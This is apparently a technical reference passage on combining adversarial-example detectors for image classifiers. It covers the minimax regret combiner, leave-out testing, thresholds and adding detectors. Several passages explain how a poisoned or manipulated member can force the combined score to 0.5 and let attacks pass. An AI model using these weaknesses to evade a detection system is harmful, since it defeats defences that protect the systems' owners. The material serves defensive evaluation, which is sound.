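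The gain in classification was smaller. Replacing the detector's general weights with category weights raised accuracy on the full test set from 81.4% to 84.9% but lowered it on clean traffic from 98.1% to 96.3%. On a second dataset, where the attacks did far more damage to the classifiers, AMDS was 52.7% accurate and the ordinary ensemble was 52.9% accurate.

The differences between the learned weights are probably more reliable than the headline AUROC, and they are evidence against using a single fixed set of weights. But choosing weights by category relies on the first stage to identify the category correctly. An attack that belongs to neither category will still get one of the two sets of weights, possibly the wrong one. Olukola and Rahimi say that performance on entirely new families of attack remains an open question.

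### Leaving attacks out of the training data

An owner can find many of these failures before an attacker does by training the combiner on all the known attacks except one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for each attack. Yang and colleagues tested FeatureLens, a single detector, in a similar way. For an ensemble, the owner must also choose the members' settings without using the held-out attack, because otherwise information about it leaks into the test. Fitting a logistic regression takes very little time, so most of the work is making the adversarial examples, which the owner needs anyway.

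Leaving one attack out of the training data at a time can make the test too easy. X-Ensemble would have passed such a test on Carlini-Wagner because DeepFool was in its training data. Leaving out every L2 attack at once would have exposed the weakness, since its AUROC on Carlini-Wagner and DDN was 49% when it was trained without any L2 attacks. An owner should therefore group related attacks and leave out a whole group each time.

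The lowest result matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. The owner should compare it with the lowest result of each member and of a plain average of the members' scores on a common scale. If the learned weights do worse than the plain average on the groups left out, their extra accuracy on known attacks is a poor reason to use them.

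## Combining detector probabilities without training data

A trained combiner's weights depend on the attacks in its training data, so they can be badly wrong for an unfamiliar attack. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes a combiner that needs no training. It computes new weights for each image, using only the member detectors' probabilities for that image. In 2024 Granese and colleagues published a revised version with a faster algorithm and more tests.

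### The problem it is meant to solve

Suppose an attacker has several ways of making adversarial examples and the defender doesn't know which one to expect. The defender has a set of detectors that other people trained, each good at recognising at least one of the attacks. But the defender has no images, clean or adversarial, and so can't retrain the detectors or measure how reliable they are.

Ensemble member k outputs a probability p_k that a given image is adversarial. The combiner turns the members' probabilities into a single probability q, and the system rejects the image if q is above a threshold. Any detector that outputs such a probability can join the ensemble. A Mahalanobis distance or a feature-squeezing score must first be converted to a probability, and fitting the conversion takes data.

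Without labelled examples to show which member to trust, Granese and colleagues look for a q that won't be too far wrong whichever member is right.

### Worst-case regret

They start from cross-entropy, a standard penalty for probability estimates. Suppose member k's probability were exactly right, so that a share p_k of images like this one really were adversarial. The average penalty for using q would be

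C(p_k, q) = −p_k log q − (1 − p_k) log(1 − q)

The aim is to choose the q that minimises the largest penalty over all the members, which is a minimax problem.

Granese and colleagues consider this problem too hard to compute and replace it with an easier one. The penalty has two parts:

C(p_k, q) = H(p_k) + D(p_k ‖ q)

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, the penalty that remains even when q equals p. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra penalty for using q when p is right:

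D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This extra penalty is called the regret. The largest total penalty can't exceed the largest entropy plus the largest regret. Since the entropies don't depend on q, the method minimises only the largest regret.

This replacement changes the answer as well as the difficulty. With only two outcomes, the original problem is easy. If some members are above 0.5 and others below, the best q is exactly 0.5, because moving it either way raises the penalty if a member on the other side is right. If all the members are on the same side, the best q is the probability closest to 0.5. Members at 0.99 and 0.70 would therefore give 0.70, and the more confident member would have no effect. Minimising regret gives 0.87, which is more useful but doesn't solve the problem that Granese and colleagues first set.

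### From regret to weights

The next step replaces the worst member with the worst set of weights. If each member has a weight w_k and the weights add up to 1, the weighted average of the regrets can't exceed the largest regret, and it equals the largest when the worst member has all the weight. So the method can look for the q that minimises this average under the worst possible weights. Von Neumann's minimax theorem lets it find the weights before q.

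Once the weights are fixed, the best q is simply the weighted average of the members' probabilities, q = Σ w_k p_k. The average regret that remains is

I(w) = H(Σ w_k p_k) − Σ w_k H(p_k)

This is the mutual information between the choice of member and the outcome. If we pick a member at random according to the weights and use its probability to draw "clean" or "adversarial", the mutual information measures how much the outcome reveals about which member we picked. It is zero if all the members agree, and large if confident members contradict each other. The combiner uses the weights that maximize it.

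The weights therefore depend only on how the members disagree about an image. A large weight doesn't mean that a member is reliable, because the method uses no evidence about which members are usually right. The weights in ENAD, by contrast, reflect how well each score separated labelled examples.

The link between regret and mutual information is an old result in information theory. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) states its general form. If one of the candidate distributions generated the data, the smallest worst-case regret equals the largest mutual information, and a weighted mixture of the candidates achieves this regret. This maximum is also the capacity of a communication channel, which is the most information the channel can carry per use.

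### Finding the weights

The 2024 version finds the weights with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which researchers developed in 1972 to calculate channel capacity. It starts with equal weights and repeats two steps. For each outcome z, clean or adversarial, it calculates the share of the mixture's probability that comes from member k:

s_k(z) = w_k p_k(z) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(z)

Here p_k(z) is the probability that member k gives to outcome z. The algorithm then sets the new weights in proportion to

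s_k(adversarial)^p_k × s_k(clean)^(1 − p_k)

and rescales them to add up to 1. A little algebra shows that this is the same as multiplying each old weight by exp(D(p_k ‖ q)) and rescaling. Members far from the current mixture gain weight, and members close to it lose weight.

For example, three members might output probabilities of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.50. With equal weights, the mixture is 0.73. The regrets are 0.269, 0.002 and 0.119, so the new weights are 38%, 29% and 33%, and the mixture rises to 0.745. As the steps repeat, the weights approach 58%, 0% and 42%, and the mixture approaches 0.79. The middle member loses its weight because its regret is never the largest.

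The 2023 version solved the same problem with a general-purpose optimiser from the SciPy library. It took 1 minute 35 seconds to process the images from one attack, compared with 5 seconds for Blahut-Arimoto on the same kind of machine. The detection results hardly changed, as expected, because both methods solve the same problem.

### Only the highest and lowest probabilities matter

Neither version of the method spells out what happens to the middle members in general. The following derivation is this reference's own.

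For any fixed q, the regret D(p ‖ q) is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Over any range of probabilities, a convex function is largest at one of the two ends. So the member with the largest regret is always the one with the highest probability, p, or the one with the lowest, r. Raising q reduces the regret for p and increases it for r, so the largest regret is smallest when the two are equal:

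D(p ‖ q) = D(r ‖ q)

Writing out both sides and solving for q gives

logit(q) = (H(r) − H(p)) / (p − r)

where logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and all the logarithms are natural, so H is in nats. If all the members agree, q is just their shared probability.

If two members output probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, their entropies are H(0.99) = 0.056 and H(0.50) = 0.693 nats. The logit of the combined probability q is (0.693 − 0.056)/0.49 = 1.30, so q is 0.79. The regret is 0.198 nats whichever member's probability is correct. If the members output 0.99 and 0.01 instead, their entropies are equal, so the logit is 0 and q is 0.50. Adding a third member at 0.70 doesn't change q in either case.

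An owner can therefore replace the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with a formula that takes one line of code. The formula gives exact answers, while Blahut-Arimoto leaves the middle members with a little weight if it stops early.

The result is always fairly close to halfway between the highest and lowest probabilities, because the weight on the highest stays between 1/e and 1 − 1/e, or about 37% and 63%. With two detectors, the combiner is thus a slightly adjusted average. It differs from an average in larger pools mainly because it leaves out the probabilities in between.

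### How a wrong member can cancel a right one

A member that is confidently wrong can cancel out one that detects the attack. The table compares the combiner with a plain average and with the "any" rule, which flags an image if the highest probability is above a threshold.

| Members' probabilities | Highest (any rule) | Average | Minimax combiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
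| 0.99, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.70, 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 four times, 0.01 once | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the any rule flags every image in the table except the last. With a threshold of 0.55, the minimax combiner flags only the first two and the last. It passes the fifth image because one member gives it a low probability of being adversarial, even though the other four give probabilities near 1 and a majority vote would have flagged it.

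The result depends heavily on how confident the disagreeing member is. If one member gives 0.99, a second member at 0.40 lowers the result to 0.74, one at 0.20 lowers it to 0.64, and one at 0.01 lowers it to 0.50. Two detectors can rank images in the same order, and so have the same AUROC, but affect the ensemble very differently because one gives more extreme probabilities. Neural networks often give extreme probabilities even when they are wrong.

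The effect depends on the threshold. If one member gives 0.99, the combined probability can't fall below about 0.49, and if one gives 0.01, it can't rise above about 0.51. One very confident member is therefore enough to flag an image when the threshold is 0.45, as under the any rule, or to pass it when the threshold is 0.55, as under the all rule. A threshold of 0.5, which an owner might choose because it looks neutral, is on the border between these two behaviours.

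A lower threshold produces more false alarms. If one member wrongly gives a clean image a probability of 0.99 and another correctly gives it 0.01, the combined probability is also 0.50. The combiner cannot distinguish this false alarm from an attack that one member missed. It can only separate these two cases from images to which every member gives a low probability.

One of the published tests probably shows this separation. One of the four small networks completely missed a PGD attack with an L1 budget of 40, but Granese and colleagues still report an AUROC of 98.8% for the combination of all four, and a false positive rate of 1.0% at 95% detection. If the failed network was confident, many of the attacked images would have had combined probabilities near 0.5, which was evidently still high enough to distinguish them from clean images.

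In the 2023 version, Granese and colleagues note that the combination was slightly less accurate than its best member on this attack. They suggest that the optimiser may have stopped too soon, or that differences in confidence between correct members may have affected the weights. A simpler explanation, supported by the formula, is that even the exact solution can do worse than the best member.

### Results with one suitable detector per attack

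The theory assumes that the pool contains an effective detector for each attack. Granese and colleagues tested this matched setting with the same four networks, which read a ResNet-18 classifier's raw class scores and differ only in the loss function used to make their PGD training examples:

- Cross-entropy rewards the attack for lowering the probability of the correct class.
- KL divergence rewards it for moving the class probabilities away from those of the original image.
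- Fisher-Rao distance also rewards it for moving them away, but measures the change geometrically.
- Gini impurity rewards it for making the classifier unsure, by spreading the probabilities over many classes.

Unlike the Gini attack, the other attacks can leave the classifier confident in a wrong class. This may be why the Gini examples were harder for the ensemble to detect.

The attacks in the test used the same loss functions as the networks in the pool. They were also multi-armed, meaning the attacker made several adversarial versions of each image and the detector had to catch every version that fooled the classifier. The table compares the combiner with the natural scene statistics (NSS) detector on CIFAR-10. "Three losses" means that Gini was left out of both the pool and the attack.

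| L∞ budget | Losses | AUROC: NSS | AUROC: combiner | FPR at 95% TPR: NSS | FPR at 95% TPR: combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | Three | 90.1% | 99.9% | 37.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.031 | Four | 87.3% | 95.6% | 46.7% | 18.8% |
| 0.0625 | Three | 98.7% | 100.0% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.0625 | Four | 97.8% | 97.3% | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| 0.125 | Three | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.125 | Four | 99.6% | 96.8% | 0.6% | 7.8% |

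The combiner did much better than NSS at the smallest and most realistic budget, even though NSS had trained on examples with that budget and the four networks had trained at 0.125. At 0.125 and above, NSS did better whenever the attack included Gini examples. Large changes disturb the pixel statistics so much that NSS catches nearly all of them.

Gini was added to the pool and the attack at the same time, so it is hard to tell which addition caused the drop. Tests with one attack at a time suggest that it was mostly the addition to the attack. With all four networks in the pool and a budget of 0.031, the combiner's AUROC was 99.1% against the cross-entropy attack and 94.8% against Gini. The Gini network did little harm to detection of the other attacks.

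On SVHN, the published AUROCs also favour the combiner. With all four losses, they are 91.9% for the combiner and 88.8% for NSS at a budget of 0.031, and about 95% and 91% at larger budgets. But the false positive rates point the other way:

| L∞ budget on SVHN | Losses | FPR at 95% TPR: NSS | FPR at 95% TPR: combiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | Three | 1.0% | 14.7% |
| 0.031 | Four | 2.1% | 25.9% |
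| 0.0625 and above | Three | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.0625 and above | Four | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The two measures for NSS can't both be correct, because a detector that catches 95% of attacks without flagging any clean images must have an AUROC of at least 95%, not 91%. The paper's other SVHN results suggest a cause. When Granese and colleagues trained NSS on larger budgets, its best AUROC and its worst false positive rate were both about 35% at a budget of 0.25, 8% at 0.3125 and 3% at 0.5. This would happen if the calculated ROC curve stopped at that false positive rate and the missing part counted as zero area. NSS's AUROC on SVHN then couldn't exceed about 91%, even if it detected attacks perfectly.

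If the false positive rates are right, NSS was the better detector on SVHN in most of these tests. The results therefore support the combiner on CIFAR-10 at small budgets, but don't show that it generally beats a good single detector, even when its main assumption holds.

Granese and colleagues compare the combiner with NSS, feature squeezing and its own members, but not with a plain average of those members. This gap is important because the combiner and the average are very similar in small pools. When a pool of two did well, averaging might have done just as well. An owner can check this with very little extra computation, since both methods use the same detector outputs.

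### What "optimal" means

The combiner is optimal in the sense that no other q has a smaller worst-case regret on that image. The calculation uses the members' probabilities but not whether the image is actually clean or adversarial, so this optimality doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate, false positive rate or AUROC.

For example, suppose every member gives an image from a new attack a 0.10 probability of being adversarial. The combined probability is also 0.10, so the attack gets through, even though the regret is zero and the combiner has worked as intended.

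Assuming that each attack has one suitable detector doesn't fully solve this problem. Even if one member correctly gives an image a 0.99 probability of being adversarial, a confidently wrong member can pull the combined probability down to 0.50. The regret relative to the correct member is then 0.64 nats, not far below the 0.69 nats for assigning 0.50 to an image that is certainly adversarial. The 0.50 is optimal only because any higher value would increase the regret if the other member were right.

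Vituri and Feder study what happens when the true distribution isn't among the candidates. They measure regret against the candidate closest to the truth, θ\*:

regret = D(truth ‖ q) − D(truth ‖ θ\*)

They find that, under certain conditions, the worst-case regret is about the same as it would be if one of the candidates were correct. But regret subtracts the error of the best candidate, so a pool that faces an unfamiliar attack can have small regret even if every candidate is far from the truth. Their work also covers predictors that can learn from many observed outcomes, whereas the combiner handles each image separately and gets no feedback on its previous answers.

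### What "zero-shot" leaves out

Granese and colleagues call the method zero-shot because fitting the combiner requires no examples. But training each of their four networks took about 1 hour 45 minutes and required both clean and adversarial images. An owner who downloads finished detectors avoids this work but relies on data that somebody else chose.

That choice can matter a great deal. Granese and colleagues compared six perturbation budgets for training the networks, and the combined AUROC on one group of attacks ranged from 58.3% to 94.6%. A defender with no data couldn't have made this comparison. Nobody has to choose attacks to fit the combiner's weights, but the attacks used to train its member detectors still affect the result.

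The owner still needs clean images to set the threshold, because the theory allows any value from 0 to 1. Clean images are usually much easier to get than examples of an unknown attack, but the owner has to recheck the threshold whenever the pool changes, because a new detector can widen the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities on clean images as well as adversarial ones.

The method also cannot check the quality of its members. In the 2023 version, Granese and colleagues warn that someone could supply a poisoned detector and make the ensemble much less reliable. Under the formula, a single member that gives 0 to selected images keeps their combined probability at 0.5 or below, however many other members give 1. A member that gave 0 to every image would do less damage, because the ranking would then depend only on each image's highest probability, as it does under the any rule.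 A test on ordinary clean images could miss the selective detector, because it behaves normally on all other images.

An attacker who can manipulate the members' outputs could exploit the same weakness without supplying a detector. If the threshold is above 0.51, the attacker only needs to make one member output 0.01.

### The same mixture for AI-written text

*MOSAIC* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2024) uses the same idea to detect AI-written text. Several language models each assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At each position in the text, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm recalculates the models' weights to find the mixture with the smallest worst-case regret.

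The score compares how surprising each token is under the mixture with how surprising it would be on average if a chosen reference model had written it. Human writing tends to be more surprising, so a high average score suggests a human author. Earlier detectors, such as Binoculars, made a similar comparison with a fixed pair of models, and their performance depended heavily on which pair was used. The AUROC of Binoculars on text from GPT-4 ranged from 29.3% to 96.9% across pairs from a single family of models. Mixing all the models avoids the search for the best pair on a validation set.

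The theory fits this task better than it fits adversarial images. The mixture predicts the next token, which the detector can observe, whereas an image detector never observes whether an image was adversarial. There are also thousands of possible tokens instead of two outcomes, so the mixture can give weight to many models, not just those with the highest and lowest probabilities. Dubois and colleagues still need some data, however. Their rule for choosing the reference model uses samples of human writing, and the final decision needs a threshold.

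## Adding a new detector to a working ensemble

A detector that works well by itself can still make an ensemble worse. Granese and colleagues added the natural scene statistics (NSS) detector to their pool of four small networks. It reduced false alarms on CIFAR-10 but often increased them on SVHN. An owner therefore has to test each new detector in the ensemble it will join. The work has seven steps:

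1. Reproduce the detector's published results, then fit it to the classifier that the ensemble protects.
2. Convert its output to the scale that the other members use.
3. Count the adversarial and clean inputs that only the new detector flags.
4. Refit or recalibrate the combiner.
5. Reset the threshold on clean images that played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Compare the old and new ensembles on the same inputs.
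7. Keep the complete old version in case the new one fails.

An owner can stop after the third step if the new detector catches too little that the others miss.

### Fitting the detector to the classifier

Reproducing the published results first helps the owner tell a coding mistake from a detector that doesn't suit the classifier. How well a detection score works can depend heavily on the classifier. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* combines a layer-reconstruction score with an output-stability score. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the reconstruction score had an AUROC of 87.8% against FGSM and the stability score had 97.8%. On a MobileNet-V2 trained on the same data, the reconstruction score had 99.0% and the stability score had 94.7%. An owner who used the ResNet results to choose one of the two scores for a MobileNet would pick the weaker one.

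The owner also has to decide what happens when the new detector crashes or returns no number. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, replaced missing probabilities with 0.5 when they combined detectors of malicious behaviour hidden in trained models. Under the minimax rule, this can pull the combined probability towards 0.5. If every working member gives a clean image 0.01, recording a crashed member as 0.5 raises the combined probability to 0.21. If they all give an attacked image 0.99, it lowers the result to 0.79. Leaving out the crashed member avoids both errors.

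### Putting the scores on a common scale

*A Few Large Shifts* uses only clean images to put its two scores on a common scale. The method finds the share of clean images that score lower than the new input, then converts this share to the matching point on a standard normal distribution. A score higher than 97.7% of clean images becomes 2, and one higher than 99.9% becomes about 3. An owner can scale a new detector's scores the same way without changing the existing detectors' scales. However, the scale has a maximum set by the number of clean images. With 5,000 images, any score above all of them becomes 3.72.

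The method then squares the two converted scores and adds them. Squaring makes an unusually low score count as suspicious too, since −3 and 3 both become 9. If only high scores are suspicious for the new detector, the owner should set its negative converted scores to zero before squaring.

This kind of converted score can't go into the minimax rule, because the rule takes the probability that an image is adversarial as input, and the score is the share of clean images with lower scores. By definition, that share is above 0.5 for half of all clean images, so the rule would treat those images as probably adversarial.

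### Counting what only the new detector catches

The value of an addition depends on the attacks that currently get through. *A Few Large Shifts* gives an identity for a system with one classifier and one detector. The system handles an adversarial input properly if the classifier still labels it correctly (event K) or the detector flags it (event Q):

P(K or Q) = P(K) + P(Q and not K)

The detector gets credit only for inputs that fool the classifier. The same reasoning extends to an ensemble that uses the any rule. Let O be the event that the old members flag the input and N the event that the new detector does:

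P(K or O or N) = P(K or O) + P(N and not O and not K)

The last term, v, is the new detector's marginal value. It is the share of adversarial inputs that fool the classifier, evade every existing detector and trigger the new one.

A detector's overall detection rate is a poor measure of its marginal value, which is the share of adversarial inputs that it catches and the old system misses. If the old system handles 90% of adversarial inputs and the new detector flags 80% of them, its marginal value could be anything from 0 to 10%. It would be 8% if the new detector's alarms were independent of what the old system handles, but they often aren't. *A Few Large Shifts* tested its detector with a classifier that resisted 55.9% of adaptive attacks. The detector flagged 73.0% of the attacked images overall, but the published rates imply that it flagged only 62% of those that fooled the classifier.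 With a much weaker classifier, which resisted 6.8% of attacks, it flagged 72.1% overall and 76% of those that fooled the classifier.

A detector with a low overall detection rate can also be useful if it catches attacks that the other detectors miss. In another test, *A Few Large Shifts* compared the stability score with a statistic that measures how much a disturbance grows between layers. On Carlini-Wagner images, the layer statistic exceeded its normal limit for 76.4% and the stability score for only 10.0%, but 9.6% of the images triggered the stability score alone. On FGSM and PGD images, the stability score added almost nothing. The layer statistic couldn't serve as a detector in practice because it needs the clean original for comparison, but an ensemble's owner can use the same method to count the images that only one real member detects.

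False alarms need the same treatment. Let c be the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly, the old members pass and the new detector flags. If a share p of inputs is adversarial, and a missed attack does h times as much harm as a false alarm, the addition is worthwhile when

p × v × h > (1 − p) × c

Suppose v is 8%, c is 0.5% and 1 in 10,000 inputs is adversarial. Adding the detector is then worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than about 625 times as harmful as a false alarm. An owner can seldom estimate this ratio, h, well, but the formula shows how large it would have to be.

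### What each combiner needs

| Combiner | What the owner has to redo | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Set the new member's threshold and, under the any rule, tighten the others to keep the total false positive rate the same | Clean images |
| Logistic regression, as in ENAD | Refit all the weights | Clean images and labelled adversarial examples from several unlike attacks |
| Minimax rule | Convert the new detector's score to a calibrated probability | Clean and adversarial images, unless its output is already calibrated |

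A detector's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the inputs it scores at 0.9 are adversarial. Under the minimax rule, an overconfident new detector can change many decisions, because the rule uses every probability without adjustment. The rule otherwise seems the easiest combiner to extend, since it has no weights to refit.

A fourth detector that reads four layers would raise the number of scores in ENAD from 12 to 16. Fitting the new weights is quick if the owner has stored the existing detectors' scores for every training image, because then only the new detector has to run. Reese and colleagues likewise trained their combiners on probabilities that the detectors had already produced, without running the detectors again.

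### Resetting the threshold

Adding a detector usually requires a new threshold for the ensemble. Suppose an ensemble sums the squares of its members' scores on the standard normal scale, and those scores are independent on clean images. With two members, a threshold of 5.99 flags 5% of clean images. With three, the same threshold flags 11.2%, and the owner has to raise it to 7.81 to get back to 5%.

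*A Few Large Shifts* divides the clean images into separate sets for fitting the detector, building the common scale and setting the threshold. The owner scores the n images in the threshold set and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target false positive rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 1,000 images and a target of 5%, this is the 951st score. The expected false positive rate is at most 5% if future clean images come from the same source. A target of 0.01%, which an owner may need when attacks are rare, requires at least 9,999 clean images.

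The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of threshold images, so any one set can give a higher rate. In repeated trials with a 5% target, sets of 100 images gave an average rate of 5.3% with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.6 points.

A change in the clean images can do far more damage. With a threshold set on ordinary images, the detector flagged 78.8% of clean images that were heavily pixelated and 35.0% of clean images with added noise. Resetting the threshold on images of the same kind brought both rates back to about 5%. An owner should therefore set the threshold on images from current traffic, provided there is good reason to think they are clean.

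### Comparing the old and new versions

If the ensemble flags an input whenever any member does, and the thresholds stay fixed, a new member can only add alarms. Once the owner tightens the thresholds or uses another combiner, the new ensemble may also miss attacks that the old one caught. The net gain is the number of newly caught attacks minus the number of newly missed ones.

Running both versions of the ensemble on the same images makes small differences easier to measure. Suppose that, out of 1,000 adversarial images that fool the classifier, the new version catches 30 that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one caught. The net gain is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6. Both versions should have the same false positive rate, since otherwise the new one may look better only because it flags more images.

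The owner can also run the new version alongside the old one on live traffic for a while without acting on the new version's alarms. This will show whether it raises many more alarms than the tests predicted, but not what share of attacks it detects, because nobody knows which inputs are attacks.

If the new version of the ensemble fails, removing the new detector isn't enough to restore the previous version, because the remaining weights and thresholds were set for the larger ensemble. The owner should store the detectors, scales, combiner and threshold as one version, along with the version of the classifier they belong to.

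### Adding NSS to four small networks

The tests by Granese and colleagues come closest to a direct experiment on adding a detector. They ran the minimax combiner with four small networks, then again with NSS as a fifth member. They tested both versions against multi-armed PGD attacks with all four loss functions. The table shows results for three of the six L∞ budgets.

| Dataset and budget | AUROC: four networks | AUROC: with NSS | FPR at 95% TPR: four networks | FPR at 95% TPR: with NSS | FPR at 95% TPR: NSS alone |
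|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 95.6% | 95.3% | 18.8% | 16.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0625 | 97.3% | 97.1% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 96.5% | 96.8% | 8.1% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| SVHN, 0.031 | 91.9% | 88.9% | 25.9% | 15.2% | 2.1% |
| SVHN, 0.0625 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 6.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 0.25 | 94.8% | 93.5% | 6.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, adding NSS reduced the false positive rate at all six budgets but changed AUROC by less than half a percentage point, so AUROC alone would have shown almost no benefit. At a budget of 0.25, this cut the false positive rate from 8.1% to 3.5%. But NSS alone had a rate of only 0.6%, so replacing the four networks with NSS would have worked better than adding it to them. At a budget of 0.031, though, the five detectors together did better than either NSS or the four networks.

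The results were worse on SVHN, where the five detectors together had a false positive rate of 13.0% at a budget of 0.0625 and every larger budget, compared with 6.0% for the four networks and 0.0% for NSS. At 0.031, adding NSS lowered the false positive rate but also lowered AUROC, so whether it helped depends on the measure.

The effect also depended on the attack budget and on which networks NSS joined, in a way nobody could have predicted from the detectors' separate results. Granese and colleagues tested smaller pools, each against attacks with matching loss functions. At a budget of 0.0625 on SVHN, adding NSS to the KL-divergence and Gini networks raised AUROC from 94.4% to 99.6%, but adding it to the cross-entropy and Gini networks lowered AUROC from 94.7% to 89.5%. At a budget of 0.125, adding NSS to the cross-entropy and Gini networks raised AUROC from 94.8% to 99.7%.

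### Why a good detector can hurt

The minimax rule depends almost entirely on the highest and lowest probabilities, and this can make an ensemble worse than both of its parts. Here is an invented example with one clean image and one attacked image:

| | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of the four networks | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Lowest of the four networks | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Four networks combined | 0.05 | 0.41 |
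| NSS | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| All five combined | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The four networks separate the images at any threshold between 0.05 and 0.41. NSS separates them at a threshold of 0.97. With all five detectors, both images get 0.50, so no threshold can separate them. NSS ranks the images correctly, but its probability for the clean image is far too high. The same thing may have happened on SVHN, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm it.

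In this example, the combiner causes the failure. Under the "any" rule, NSS could keep its own threshold of 0.97 and would flag only the attacked image. The same should hold for the real SVHN tests at 0.0625 and above, where NSS alone caught 95% of attacks with almost no false alarms. If a new detector lowers an ensemble's performance, the owner should recalibrate the detector's probabilities or try a different combiner before rejecting it.

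Adding scores together can also make detection worse. On ImageNet, the reconstruction score in *A Few Large Shifts* had an AUROC of 92.2% against Carlini-Wagner and the stability score had 94.1%, but their combination had only 91.2%. One likely reason is that a second score adds variation on clean images, which raises the threshold needed to keep the same false positive rate. Suppose one member gives an attacked image a score of 2.3 on the normal scale, or 5.29 when squared. That member alone would flag the image, because its threshold at a 5% false positive rate is 3.84. If a new member gives the image 0.5, the sum of squares is 5.54, which is below the two-member threshold of 5.99, so the ensemble misses the image.

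A trained combiner can avoid this by giving an unhelpful score little weight. But it may give a new score too much weight because the score works well on the training attacks, as happened with local intrinsic dimensionality in ENAD.

### Combining detectors from several teams

The TrojAI programme provides more encouraging evidence from a related task. Reese and colleagues kept the trojan detectors submitted by the teams that had a cross-entropy loss below 0.44 on a set of test models, where always answering 50% would give 0.69. They then trained two combiners, a linear regression on the detectors' probabilities and a support vector machine on a condensed version of them.

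In the first three rounds, which used image classifiers trained on synthetic traffic signs, the combined detectors consistently did best on the test models. These results may be somewhat inflated, because Reese and colleagues had used the same test models to choose which detectors to combine. The random forests also did better with several teams' detectors than with one team's. Both results support adding detectors that other people developed independently, though finding a tampered model is a different problem from finding an altered image.

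Reese and colleagues counted every submitted version as a separate detector, and some were probably closely related. Their linear regression handles this by using LASSO, which adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. A detector keeps a weight above zero only if it reduces the error by enough to outweigh the penalty, so near-copies tend to drop out. The support vector machine keeps every detector, so the final ensemble takes more compute to run.

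### Running costs

An ensemble such as ENAD costs roughly as much to run as its members do together. Members that read the same classifier can share one run of it, but each still has its own calculations. *A Few Large Shifts* reports the costs of three detectors protecting a ResNet-110, a small classifier with 1.73 million parameters:

| Detector | Operations (billions) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
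| Latent Neighborhood Graph, which compares an input with stored examples | 0.29 | 8.33 |
| BEYOND | 0.72 | 20.62 |
| Reconstruction and stability scores | 0.49 | 2.59 |

All three together would take about 1.5 billion operations and 31.5 million parameters, 18 times the classifier's parameter count. The graph detector needs the least computation, but the reconstruction and stability scores need much less memory, so the least demanding addition depends on which resource the owner is short of.

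Detectors that compare inputs with stored examples can become very large. A detector that stores 1,024 numbers for each of 40,000 images holds 41 million numbers. If it also records how every pair of images is connected, the total rises to 1.64 billion, or 948 times the size of the ResNet-110.

The owner can sometimes shrink a detector instead of leaving it out. On a ResNet-110, shrinking the reconstruction networks from 3.0 to 0.24 times the classifier's size lowered AUROC against PGD by only 0.3 percentage points. On a MobileNet, shrinking them from 1.9 to 0.07 times the classifier's size lowered it from 97.4% to 87.7%.

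Adding a detector can also slow the ensemble down. In timings by Granese and colleagues, their method took about 5 seconds to process the images from one attack, and NSS took 20. Running one after the other would take about 25 seconds, five times as long as their method alone. Running them in parallel would take about 20 seconds.

Under the any rule, running the fast members first saves little time. The slow detector can skip inputs that a fast member has already flagged, but most traffic is clean and passes the fast members, so the slow detector must still check it. Running the slow detector only on inputs that the fast members score as slightly suspicious would save much more time. However, it would then never run on attacks that they score as entirely normal, and catching those may be the main reason for having it.

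### Removing members

An owner can find detectors to remove by calculating each one's marginal value in the current pool. A detector that catches nothing the others miss can go, but the owner should remove only one at a time and recalculate the remaining values after each removal. Two near-copies both have a marginal value of zero because each catches what the other does, but removing both could lose many detections.

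A detector's performance alone is a poor guide to its value in an ensemble. Granese and colleagues compared every combination of their four networks and NSS against a wide range of attacks. The Gini network was weak alone, but they concluded that a good ensemble needed it.

Tests with ordinary attacks can also make a useful member look redundant. In *A Few Large Shifts*, the reconstruction score alone was almost perfect against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, so the stability score could add almost nothing. But under an adaptive attack, a system with both scores handled 33.7% of images at a 5% false positive rate, compared with about 17% for either score alone.

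In one round, five selected trojan detectors did nearly as well as the full set. The owner of an image ensemble should also compare a selection with the full set, using attacks that the combiner didn't train on, because a detector that is useless against every known attack may be the only one that catches a new attack.

### Replacing the classifier

Replacing the protected classifier affects some members much more than others. NSS uses only the pixels, so it still runs unchanged, though its training examples were made to fool the old classifier. Feature squeezing needs a new threshold. The Mahalanobis, local intrinsic dimensionality and one-class SVM detectors have to learn the new classifier's hidden values from clean images, and the reconstruction score needs new networks. The combiner and final threshold need refitting in every case.

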